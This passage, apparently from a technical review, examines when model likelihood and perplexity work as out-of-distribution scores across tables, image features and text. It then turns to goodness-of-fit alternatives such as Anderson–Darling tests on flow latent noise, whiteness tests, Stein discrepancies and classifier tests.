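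The flow had the highest mean AUROC, 0.8575, against 0.8363 for the next-best method. It also had the best average rank among the 14 methods, 3.74. It came first or second on 40 per cent of the tables, and ninth or lower on only 6 per cent. Each method used one group of settings for all the tables, chosen to maximise its mean AUROC. An operator without labelled anomalies couldn't tune a detector this way, but every method had the same advantage.

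The plain likelihood also did better overall than the typicality test. This suggests that most anomalies in these tables have low densities, so also rejecting points with high densities mainly adds false alarms.

The flow was NICE, an early design whose coupling layers shift values but don't scale them, unlike those of RealNVP and Glow. The volume term is therefore the same for every record, so if the latent noise is Gaussian, the score ranks records only by how far their noise vectors lie from the centre. This may help on tables, where NICE did better overall than RealNVP. But a fixed volume term can't fully explain the success, because the constant-volume Glow of Nalisnick and colleagues still gave house numbers a higher likelihood than photographs.

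### What counts as a failure

Kim and colleagues call a result counterintuitive if more than a fraction β of the rival methods have a higher AUROC than the likelihood and all of those methods lead by more than γ. They tried values of β from 8/13 to 12/13 and of γ from 0.3 to 0.6, and no table met both conditions.

The definition is meant to exclude tables that are hard for every detector. On a table called yeast, the flow's AUROC was 0.4652, so an anomaly had a higher likelihood than a normal record in about 53 per cent of pairs. Seven of the 13 other detectors did better, one of them by only 0.0002, and eight of the 13 also scored below 0.5. Yeast therefore doesn't count as a failure, which is reasonable when choosing between detectors, but a low likelihood still doesn't indicate an anomaly on that table.

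The condition on the closest rival also makes the definition sensitive to which rivals are included. Kim and colleagues' example of a counterintuitive result is Glow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.064 when other detectors exceed 0.90. If the rivals included the PixelCNN++ model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, which scored 0.158, the smallest gap would be 0.094. The best-known failure of likelihood would then not count as counterintuitive for any γ between 0.3 and 0.6.

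The main finding doesn't depend on this definition. The flow's AUROC was below 0.5 only on the yeast table and below 0.6 on only five of the 47 tables. No competing method beat it by more than 0.1663 on any table.

### Dimension and correlation

One reason Kim and colleagues give for why tables differ from images is that tables have fewer dimensions. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Their proof assumes that features are independent and that foreign data have low enough entropy to score higher than normal data under a perfect model. Under these conditions, they prove that a lower bound on the average score gap (normal minus foreign) falls in proportion to the number of dimensions.

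In the earlier Gaussian example, where the foreign data have half the model's standard deviation, the AUROC is practically zero in 3,072 dimensions, 0.02 in ten, 0.20 in two and 0.30 in one. Fewer dimensions make the reversal milder but don't remove it, so low dimension alone can't explain a mean AUROC of 0.86. The anomalies must also tend to lie where normal records are sparse.

An experiment on images gave a similar result. Kim and colleagues reduced images to a smaller number of roughly independent components and trained RealNVP on them. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, as the out-of-distribution data, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. With the datasets swapped, it fell from 0.993 to 0.862. An ordinary table can have 30 columns, yet with 30 components the house numbers still had the higher likelihood in most pairs.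 By contrast, the flow reached an AUROC of 0.875 on the widest table in ADBench, which has 1,555 columns.

The other reason is that columns such as age and blood pressure are less strongly correlated than neighbouring pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows exploit the strong correlations between neighbouring pixels. Kim and colleagues measured correlation indirectly by dividing each dataset's estimated intrinsic dimension by its number of features. The ratio was at most 2 per cent for four image datasets and between 39 and 81 per cent for four example tables.

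The evidence within tables is weaker. Of the 28 tables on which the flow ranked third or lower, 75 per cent had a ratio below 0.4. This supports the explanation only if such ratios are less common among the other 19 tables. Kim and colleagues' conclusion also excludes raw genomic data, which can have tens of thousands of highly correlated columns.

Higher dimension can also worsen detection through model error. In another experiment, the normal and foreign data came from Gaussians with different means but equal entropy. An exact density would give the normal data a higher average likelihood in any number of dimensions. Yet when NICE learned the density from 10,000 samples, its AUROC fell towards 0.5 as the dimension grew. The decline disappeared when a hyperbolic tangent replaced the network's ReLU-like activation function, so it depended on the architecture as well as the dimension.

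### Likelihoods of learned features

A density model can also take image features as input instead of pixels. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) used an encoder, a network already trained on images, to convert each image into a list of numbers, its features. A diffusion model then learned the density of the features of in-distribution images, and the log-likelihood of a new image's features served as its score.

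The in-distribution images came from ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 categories of photograph. The out-of-distribution images came from four other collections, including close-up textures and the plants and animals of iNaturalist. With features from ViT, a transformer trained to classify images, the average AUROC was 0.952. A version that also used the classifier's predicted category reached 0.964, compared with 0.962 for the best of nine established detectors that use label information. Ding and colleagues conclude that "likelihood is not inherently flawed" and attribute the earlier failures to properties of pixel space.

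The next table gives average AUROCs over the four foreign collections for the version without labels and two other scores. One measures the distance to nearby training features. The other, called the residual, measures how far the features depart from the main directions of variation in the training set.

| Encoder | Training of the encoder | Likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
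| ViT | Labelled images | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.927 |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 |
| DINO | Unlabelled images | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.900 |
| ResNet50d | Labelled images | 0.832 | 0.897 | 0.867 |
| MAE | Unlabelled images | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 |

The choice of encoder matters more than the choice of score. DINO and MAE are the cleanest comparison because they have the same architecture, training dataset and number of features (768). DINO learns to give similar features to different views of one picture, while MAE learns to fill in hidden patches. With MAE's features, the likelihood AUROC against iNaturalist was 0.414, so the ranking was reversed again. Reducing an image to a few hundred numbers is therefore not enough to make the likelihood work as an out-of-distribution score.

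Kim and colleagues' results on features support the same conclusion. NICE beat all the other neural methods on nine of ten sets of image or text features, but its AUROC on those nine ranged from 0.953 for CIFAR-10 to 0.584 for SVHN. It lost only on IMDB film reviews, where it performed at chance.

### What the encoder contributes

An encoder determines the coordinates in which the detector measures density. Unlike an invertible change of coordinates, it also discards information, so two images with the same features get the same score, however different they look. This is useful if the images differ only in lighting, but not if one comes from a faulty camera that the operator wants to detect.

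The encoder also supplies information about possible out-of-distribution images. The density model trained only on in-distribution images, but the ViT encoder had trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 categories, so the encoder's features already distinguished many kinds of object that ImageNet-1K leaves out.

Medical images show how specific this knowledge can be. Ding and colleagues treated microscope images of tissue without tumours as normal and images with tumours as out-of-distribution. The likelihood separated the two with an AUROC of 0.894 when it used features from Uni, an encoder trained on tissue images, but only 0.613 with features from DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs. Someone who picks Uni has already made a judgement about which differences between images matter.

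With suitable features, improving the density model can improve detection. Ding and colleagues trained diffusion models with various settings on DINOv2 features and found that the more accurate models detected foreign images better. In Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath's experiments on pixels, a less accurate model sometimes did better. Ding and colleagues tested only one encoder, so their result may not hold for features that separate foreign images poorly.

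Likelihood can be a competitive score in well-chosen coordinates, as Ding and colleagues argue. But Le Lan and Dinh's objection still applies, because a further invertible transformation of the features could change the ranking.

### How perplexity works

A language model is an autoregressive model of text, which assigns a probability to each token, a word or part of a word. For a text of T tokens, the usual score is the perplexity:

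PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)))

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as if there had been four equally likely tokens at each step. A detector flags texts with high perplexity.

Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens, T, matters because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. A 20-token sentence with a perplexity of 50 has a log-probability of −78, while a 200-token review with a perplexity of 20 has one of −599, even though the model predicts the review much better. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on paragraph-long IMDB film reviews and tested it on the one- or two-sentence reviews of SST-2. The AUROC was close to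 0 with the total log-probability and 0.969 with perplexity.

Averaging over tokens creates a different weakness, because predictable repetition lowers the perplexity. Suppose a 20-token sentence has a perplexity of 30, and someone adds 20 repetitive tokens that the model predicts with probability 0.9. The total log-probability falls slightly, but the perplexity drops to about 5.8, so the text looks much more normal. Arora and colleagues tested GPT-2 on sentence pairs to which the phrase "and true is true" had been added five times. The AUROC against ordinary pairs was 0.196. It was 0.045 for pairs whose sentences were nearly identical, with a word replaced by its opposite.

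Perplexity also depends on how familiar the wording is. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses it to estimate how unusual a statement is for a model whose training data are unavailable. The study checked this approach on OLMo, whose training data are public, and found that perplexity was highly correlated with counts of short word sequences in those data. Perplexity is therefore a reasonable guide to how well the training data cover a statement's wording, but an unfamiliar idea in familiar words can still have low perplexity.

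### Shifts in style and in subject

Arora and colleagues distinguish two kinds of natural shift. In a background shift, the style or genre changes but the task stays the same, for example when a film-review classifier receives restaurant reviews. In a semantic shift, the content that determines the label changes, for example when a news classifier receives articles on a new subject.

They found that perplexity did better than a classifier's confidence on 11 of 12 background shifts. With SST-2 as the training data and IMDB as the foreign data, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.979, against 0.662 for confidence. It did worse on both semantic shifts. For example, with the five most common subjects in a news collection as normal and the rest as foreign, perplexity scored 0.602 and confidence 0.789. Most words in a news article don't depend strongly on its subject, so perplexity, which averages over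 all the words, can hide the effect of the few that do.

Detecting a shift is also different from detecting a mistake. The classifier trained on SST-2 was 93.8 per cent accurate on similar reviews and 94.4 per cent accurate on Yelp's reviews of businesses. Perplexity separated the two sources with an AUROC of 0.987, so a detector based on it would have rejected many reviews that the classifier handled well. For computer code, by contrast, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* that changes in syntactic structure cut classification accuracy by 12.6 to 15.7 per cent, yet no detector they tested reached an AUROC of 0.59.

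### Recent results for language models

Some detectors score the text a model generates instead of the text it receives. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) reported that a summariser trained on BBC news had lower perplexity on CNN and Daily Mail articles than on BBC articles. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem, with output perplexity reaching an AUROC of only 0.417 for CNN and Daily Mail articles but 0.826 for Reddit posts, and averaging 0.638 over four out-of-distribution sources. The paper's own method, which examines the model's internal features for each output token, averaged 0.964.

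Perplexity was more competitive in English-to-French translation, with a mean AUROC of 0.723 against 0.774 for the new method. Hofmann and colleagues explain that the source sentence leaves a translator few choices, while an article has many good summaries. A summary can therefore have high perplexity because the model had several good options, so the score mixes entropy with misfit. Perplexity was still unreliable in translation, scoring 0.913 on computing texts but only 0.451 on legal ones, perhaps because legal language is formulaic.

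Researchers also use perplexity to compare whole collections of text. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) uses it as one of four measures of natural shift between groups of prompts, across 192 settings. Averaging over a group reduces noise, but the average still combines the text's entropy with the model's misfit.

A second language model can help to separate them. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on in-distribution text and compared the raw likelihood with a likelihood ratio between the fine-tuned model and the base model. The table gives AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

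| In-distribution text | Foreign text | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups posts | SST-2 film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups posts | IMDB film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | Requests outside its scope | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |
| Ordinary emails (SpamAssassin) | Spam emails | 0.964 | 0.960 |
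| Ordinary emails (Enron) | Spam emails | 0.721 | 0.991 |

The score in the first row is near zero mostly because newsgroup posts are much longer than SST-2 reviews and the raw likelihood is not averaged over tokens. A 13-billion-parameter model did no better, at 0.009. The ratio corrects for length because both models score the same tokens.

The ratio also fails in some cases. With a version of Llama 2 specialised in mathematics, its AUROC for separating mathematics questions from general reading questions was only 0.214. Including the model's answers raised the AUROC to 0.653.

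On text messages, the raw likelihood beat the ratio. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues point out that spammers often misspell words on purpose, so their messages don't resemble the ordinary language that the base model describes. The raw likelihood implicitly compares each message with a uniform distribution instead, which suits misspelled text better. On the Enron emails, the ratio to the base model worked far better. The choice of score should therefore depend on what the out-of-distribution text is likely to be.

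## Replacing the likelihood value with a full goodness-of-fit test

A likelihood score reduces an input to one number before it is tested. To check whether a model fits a single measured quantity, statisticians usually compare the whole observed distribution with the predicted one. This approach can also work for a neural density model, and one form of it works even for a single image.

### Making the prediction uniform

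The first step is the change of coordinates that Raja used, the probability integral transform u = F(x), where F is the model's cumulative distribution function. Every data set then has a likelihood of 1 under the model, but the values of u are uniformly distributed only if the model is right, so we can still test the fit by checking whether they are uniform.

An exponential model with a mean of 2 microseconds gives the same likelihood to ten exponential-looking lifetimes and to ten lifetimes of exactly 2 microseconds. The transform u = 1 − e^(−t/2) spreads the exponential-looking times fairly evenly between 0.05 and 0.96 but maps every identical one to 0.63. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions, is 0.07 for the exponential-looking times and 0.63 for the identical ones. If the mean of 2 was chosen in advance, a gap of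 0.63 or more should occur about once in 5,000 data sets of ten.

Cowan and Lista note that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is especially sensitive to shifts in location. It is weaker in the tails, where both cumulative distributions are close to 0 or 1 and the gap between them can't be large. The Anderson–Darling statistic corrects for this by squaring the gap at every point and dividing by F(1 − F), which is small in the tails. For n transformed values in ascending order, it equals

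A² = −n − (1/n) Σ (2i − 1) [ln u₍ᵢ₎ + ln(1 − u₍ₙ₊₁₋ᵢ₎)]

If the model is correct and fully specified, A² exceeds about 2.5 in 5 per cent of data sets. A² is 0.09 for the exponential-looking lifetimes and 4.6 for the identical ones.

Rosenblatt's transformation does the same in many dimensions, using each variable's distribution given the earlier ones. If the model is right, the results are independent as well as uniform, and converting each u to the corresponding point of a standard normal distribution gives independent normal values. A tester can therefore check whether the values have the right distribution and whether they depend on one another.

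### Testing a fitted model

The usual thresholds assume that nobody used the data to choose the model. Fitting a parameter to the same data moves the predicted curve closer to them. For ten lifetimes, the 5 per cent threshold of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is 0.41 if the mean is known in advance and about 0.33 if it is fitted. Keutelian (1991), in *The Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test When Parameters Are Estimated From Data*, points out that when parameters are fitted, the statistic's distribution also depends on the family being tested, so one table no longer works for every model.

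The standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is too lenient when the curve has been fitted to the same data. *Parametric Bootstrap of Kolmogorov–Smirnov Test* (2024) gives an example with 200 normal values and a normal curve fitted to them. The standard test gives a p-value of 0.83, while a calculation that allows for the fitting gives about 0.45. Neither p-value would reject the fit, but the difference matters for worse fits. For 200 values, the standard 5 per cent threshold for the test statistic is about 0.095 and the correct one is about 0.063, so the standard test accepts fits between the two that should be rejected. *Chi-square, K-S, and bootstrap* (Babu, 2022) lists this error among the common misuses of the test in astronomy.

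The remedy is the parametric bootstrap. The tester simulates many data sets from the fitted model, refits the model to each one, and checks how often the simulated statistic is at least as large as the one computed from the real data. The physicists whom Heinrich criticised also used simulation, so their mistake was choosing the wrong statistic.

Testing a fitted model on fresh data causes the opposite problem. In *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models*, Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues (2026) fitted a normal distribution to normally distributed samples, then tested the fit on new samples. As the test set grew larger than the training set, the test eventually rejected the model. If the standard deviation is 1, a mean fitted to 1,000 training values is typically wrong by about 0.03. A test set of 100,000 values is large enough to reveal that error,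 because it gives the mean to within about 0.003. With enough test data, any sufficiently powerful test will therefore reject any fitted model.

Badaracco and colleagues instead test whether the data are compatible with the model, allowing for the statistical uncertainty of its fit. In the normal example, the median p-value stayed near 0.5 with up to a million test values. The method needs a good estimate of that uncertainty. They could calculate it for mixtures of Gaussians, but their estimate from an ensemble of normalizing flows was too small to explain the flows' errors on large test sets. For a large neural network, a rejection may therefore only mean that the test set was big enough to reveal ordinary estimation error.

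### One image as 3,072 observations

A normalizing flow already contains a transformation like Rosenblatt's. A perfect flow maps images from the training distribution to standard Gaussian noise, so the 3,072 coordinates of one image's latent noise are independent draws from a one-dimensional normal distribution. A single image therefore provides a large enough sample for a classical goodness-of-fit test.

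Bomatter and colleagues use this in a detector called Signal in the Noise (SITN). They trained flow-matching models on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA. The detector works as follows:

1. Run the flow backwards from the image to its latent noise.
2. Compute the Anderson–Darling statistic of the 3,072 coordinates against a standard normal distribution. A wrong mean, spread or shape makes it larger.
3. Compute the power spectrum of the noise, which gives the strength of each frequency, and divide the spectrum's standard deviation by its mean. Independent normal values give a ratio of about 1. Correlated coordinates concentrate the power in a few frequencies, which raises the ratio.
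4. Convert each statistic to its quantile among held-out normal images, and take the larger quantile as the score. An image at the 60th percentile on one statistic and the 99th on the other scores 0.99.
5. Choose the threshold from a second group of held-out images, so that the desired share of them, such as 5 per cent, score above it.

The last step matters because an image can get a high quantile on either statistic. If the two statistics were independent, 9.75 per cent of normal images would score above 0.95 on at least one of them. Calibrating on the combined score corrects for this even if the statistics are dependent.

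The method needs no foreign images and no volume term. With the CIFAR-10 model, its AUROC was 0.946 against SVHN, where the typicality test and DoSE had reached about 0.8. Against CelebA faces it was 0.671, where both of those tests had done worse than chance. On CIFAR-10-C, the damaged CIFAR-10 images, it averaged 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE.

The two statistics complement each other, since the Anderson–Darling statistic was better at detecting changes in brightness and the power spectrum was better at detecting motion blur. SITN reached 0.97 on JPEG compression, which the typicality test failed to detect. Its weakest result was 0.60 on altered contrast, which the typicality test and DoSE both detected better.

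Some ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs also failed the test, with very high Anderson–Darling scores. The flow did not turn large areas of plain background into Gaussian noise, either in these photographs or in images of house numbers, and the patches remained visible in the latent noise. The test correctly detected that the noise was not Gaussian, but the cause was an error in the flow, which Bomatter and colleagues suspect comes from the network's architecture.

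### What calibration guarantees

A threshold set on real images controls false alarms even if the flow is a poor model, but the proved guarantee is loose. With 5,000 calibration images, Bomatter and colleagues' bound allows the true rate to exceed the chosen one by up to 14.6 percentage points, at 95 per cent confidence. A simpler argument lowers this limit to about 2.7 points if we ignore ties, because only sampling error in the second group of images matters once the first group has fixed the score. In the experiment, the actual false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 test images was close to the chosen rate.

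Controlling false alarms does not guarantee power. A detector that flagged 5 per cent of all inputs at random would have a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, but it would flag out-of-distribution inputs no more often than in-distribution ones. If SITN's scores for photographs and faces followed normal distributions of equal width, an AUROC of 0.671 would mean catching only about 15 per cent of faces at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

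Bomatter and colleagues also analyse missed detections, but only for foreign inputs whose latent noise is Gaussian with the wrong standard deviation. For these inputs, the length of the noise vector is the best possible statistic, so this case doesn't show why a fuller test is needed. The power-spectrum ratio can't distinguish these inputs from in-distribution ones, because rescaling the noise doesn't change the ratio.

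Calibration on real images also prevents SITN from testing whether the flow fits, because the threshold adjusts to any errors the flow makes on normal images. Testing the fit requires the theoretical distribution of the statistic. In *Making Generative Models Know What They Don't Know via Hypothesis Testing*, Kurscheidt and Vergari test the flow by computing a p-value from the latent noise of each held-out image and checking whether these p-values are uniform, as they should be if the flow fits. To judge single inputs, they recalibrate the statistic, and they recommend the resulting scores only if the flow fits well enough.

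*Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) also combines two tests, but without latent noise. It uses the typicality test and a classical test on the gradient of the likelihood, so the method works with any differentiable generative model.

### The all-ones vector again

The vector with 1 in every coordinate passes the typicality test, but it fails both parts of SITN when treated as latent noise. Its Anderson–Darling statistic is about 3,114, above the 5 per cent threshold of about 2.5. All its power lies at frequency zero, so its spectrum ratio is √3,071, or about 55.4, instead of 1.

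Other vectors of the same length fail only one part of the test. If each coordinate is randomly 1 or −1, the spectrum looks like that of ordinary noise, but the Anderson–Darling statistic is about 552. If the coordinates match a normal distribution exactly but are sorted from lowest to highest, the Anderson–Darling statistic is close to zero, and the pattern shows up in the spectrum.

Some vectors from other distributions still pass, as Zhang and colleagues' theorem implies. Suppose the first 1,536 coordinates are independent normal values and the rest repeat them with random signs. Such a vector usually passes both parts of the test because the repeated values are uncorrelated with the originals and have the right distribution. Comparing the absolute values in the two halves would reveal the repetition.

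The test result also depends on which flow the tester uses, even among flows that define the same density. Rotating the latent noise leaves a standard Gaussian unchanged, so adding a rotation after a flow does not change the density assigned to any image. Some rotation turns the all-ones vector into one that looks like an ordinary normal sample, and SITN would then accept the input. The method therefore relies on training to produce a flow that leaves recognisable structure in the noise of out-of-distribution images. Bomatter and colleagues' pictures suggest that theirs does, since the noise of images with a high spectrum ratio shows patterns like a checkerboard.

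### Testing for whiteness

Wang and colleagues had used a similar idea in 2020 with a weaker requirement. Transforming images into fully independent values needs a very accurate model, so they tested only whether the transformed values were uncorrelated, a property known as whiteness. They predicted each colour value from the earlier ones, subtracted the prediction and rescaled the remainder. This requires accurate predictions of the average, but not of the whole distribution. The Box–Pierce statistic then measures the remaining correlation:

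Q = d Σ ρ̂ₗ²

Here d is the number of values and ρ̂ₗ is the estimated correlation between values l places apart. For images, Wang and colleagues included only distances l corresponding to vertical steps, because these were the most likely to reveal structure.

A typicality test can't detect a vector made by drawing a point on a circle of radius √2 and repeating its two coordinates until the vector is full. The squared length always equals the dimension d, but values two places apart are identical, so the autocorrelation statistic Q is very large. The all-ones vector fails the Q test for the same reason. Random values of 1 and −1 usually pass it because they are uncorrelated, and so does independent noise with half the correct standard deviation.

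Wang and colleagues tried the test with a neural autoregressive model and with a multivariate Gaussian fitted to the pixels. The Gaussian predicts each value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. The table compares the Gaussian's AUROCs with Bomatter and colleagues' results for a flow.

| Trained on | OOD inputs | Flow: likelihood | Flow: SITN | Gaussian: likelihood | Gaussian: whiteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
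| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.946 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.671 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.910 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.986 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

Changing only the statistic raised the Gaussian's AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.02 to 0.95. A likelihood score can therefore fail even when the model contains enough information to detect the out-of-distribution images.

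The Gaussian also did as well as the much more powerful flow on all four pairs. The studies prepared their images separately, so the close agreement may be partly chance, but correlations between pixels are enough to separate these datasets. Wang and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks don't show whether a model recognises what an image depicts, and this limitation also applies to SITN's high AUROCs.

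### Groups and batches

If a camera freezes on an ordinary picture, a test on one image can't detect the fault because each copy is a normal image, so the test needs a group of images. Jiang, Sun and Yu (2022), in *Revisiting Flow Generative Models for Group-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, test groups of five or ten. They map each image to its latent noise, project the noise vectors onto 50 random directions, run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test along each direction and average the results.

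Projecting onto random directions can reveal dependence that tests of single coordinates miss. If two standard normal coordinates have a correlation of 0.8, each has the correct distribution on its own, but their difference divided by √2 has a variance of 0.2 instead of 1. For the frozen camera, the whole group projects to one point in every direction, so the gap is always at least 0.5. Ten independent normal values produce a gap that large less than 1 per cent of the time.

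With a RealNVP flow trained on CIFAR-10, increasing the group size from five to ten images raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.99 against SVHN and from 0.76 to 0.89 against CelebA, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 against LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. Jiang and colleagues also offer a version of the test for imperfect flows. It compares the projected noise with that of training images instead of with a normal distribution, and it reached 0.70 against LSUN with groups of ten. This version tests whether two sets of images differ, and does not show whether the flow fits the data.

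The method loses its advantage when a group contains only one image. The average over many random directions then depends only on the length of the noise vector, so the all-ones vector would pass the test. Jiang and colleagues treat the images as the sample, whereas SITN uses the coordinates of one image.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* tests batches with a probabilistic circuit, a model that builds a distribution from simple ones by repeatedly mixing and multiplying them. Each node of the circuit is a distribution over some of the variables. The method records the likelihood of each input at many nodes, averages these over the batch, and measures how far the averages are from the ones the circuit predicts. The test therefore uses many numbers besides the likelihood under the whole circuit, and the nodes with the largest differences show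 which variables have changed.

For suitably structured circuits, the expected averages and their covariances can be calculated exactly, so the threshold needs no held-out data. The test therefore compares a batch with the circuit's own distribution, but without calibration on real data, a large enough batch of normal data will fail if the circuit fits that data imperfectly. Data from a foreign source will pass at any batch size if the source has the expected average likelihood at every chosen node. The method currently handles only discrete variables, and its threshold relies on a large-batch approximation, so it is unsuited to single inputs.

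### Stein tests

Some models, including many energy-based ones, give a density only up to an unknown constant factor. *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests* (Liu, Lee and Jordan, 2016) avoids the need to know this constant by using the score function s(x), the gradient of the model's log-density with respect to x. Taking the logarithm turns the constant factor into an added constant, which has zero gradient.

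The test relies on Stein's identity. In one dimension, if the data come from the model, then for every suitable smooth function f,

E[s(x) f(x) + f′(x)] = 0

For a standard normal model, s(x) = −x. Choosing f(x) = 1 checks that the mean is zero, and f(x) = x checks that the average of x² is 1. Data that take the values 1 and −1 equally often pass both checks but fail the one with f(x) = x³, because the average of 3x² − x⁴ is 2 instead of zero.

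Kernel Stein discrepancy searches a large family of functions at once for the biggest violation. Liu and colleagues show that the result reduces to an average over pairs of observations:

u(x, x′) = k s(x)·s(x′) + s(x)·∇ₓ′k + s(x′)·∇ₓk + trace(∇ₓ∇ₓ′k)

Here k(x, x′) is a kernel that measures the similarity of two observations. The threshold comes from a bootstrap that gives the observations random weights. Under certain conditions, the test detects any fixed error in the model, given enough data. *Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Stein Sampling in R* (Gao and Arias-Castro, 2026) provides software for independent and serially dependent observations.

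A single input can only be paired with itself, which with a Gaussian kernel gives the squared length of the score plus a constant. Under a standard Gaussian model, the squared length of the score is again the squared length of the input, so the all-ones vector passes the test.

Even with many observations, the test can miss wrong proportions between well-separated groups. Suppose a model generates photographs half the time and house numbers the other half, with almost no overlap, and the data are all photographs. Near a photograph, the weight of one half is a constant factor in the density, so the score is almost the same as for a model that generates only photographs. In an experiment in *Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (2023), the test's power fell to about its false-alarm rate when the groups were far apart. Perturbing the data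 before the test restored almost perfect power. *Controlling Moments with Kernel Stein Discrepancies* (2022) found that the kernel also affects whether the discrepancy reveals a wrong proportion.

### Training a classifier to find the difference

Samples from that model would reveal the error at once, since half would be house numbers. In a classifier test, the tester trains a classifier to distinguish real data from samples from the model. If the model's distribution matches the data distribution, no classifier can do better than chance on new examples.

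Grosso, Letizia and colleagues (2023) warn in *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing* against treating the classifier's accuracy as a measure of fit. With 2,000 real and 2,000 reference values, half of them kept for testing, accuracy averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.011 if the model is correct. An accuracy of 0.54 would therefore be strong evidence against the model, even though it is low for a classifier.

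Their own method, the New Physics Learning Machine, searches for unexpected signals in particle collisions. It trains a flexible function to estimate the log-ratio between the data density and the reference density, then uses the likelihood ratio as the test statistic. This resembles Baker and Cousins's test for histograms, but the learned function replaces the free parameter for each bin and provides the data-fitted reference that unbinned likelihoods lack. Because the method trains and evaluates the function on the same data, the tester must retrain it on every simulated data set to get a valid p-value. In Grosso and colleagues' comparisons, the method was generally more sensitive than a test based on accuracy.

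The test can detect only differences that the alternative distribution can represent. For example, Grosso and colleagues tested a standard normal model on 50 values drawn from a mixture of two Gaussians. When the alternative was a single Gaussian with adjustable mean and variance, the p-value was 0.68, because the best single Gaussian looked much like the model. With two adjustable Gaussians, the p-value fell to 0.05. With 15, the test again failed to detect the difference, because an alternative that flexible also fits the random fluctuations in data from a correct model.

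One new image is not enough to train such a classifier. A classifier already trained on real images and model samples can score the new image, but the score is an extrapolation if neither set contains anything similar.

Sampling also limits what the test can show about the model. If a model trained on photographs generated house numbers 1 per cent of the time, 300 samples would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. But Nalisnick and colleagues' model could have produced its scores while generating house numbers so rarely that no feasible number of samples would include one. A model could therefore pass every test that compares its samples with real photographs and still give house numbers a higher likelihood than photographs.
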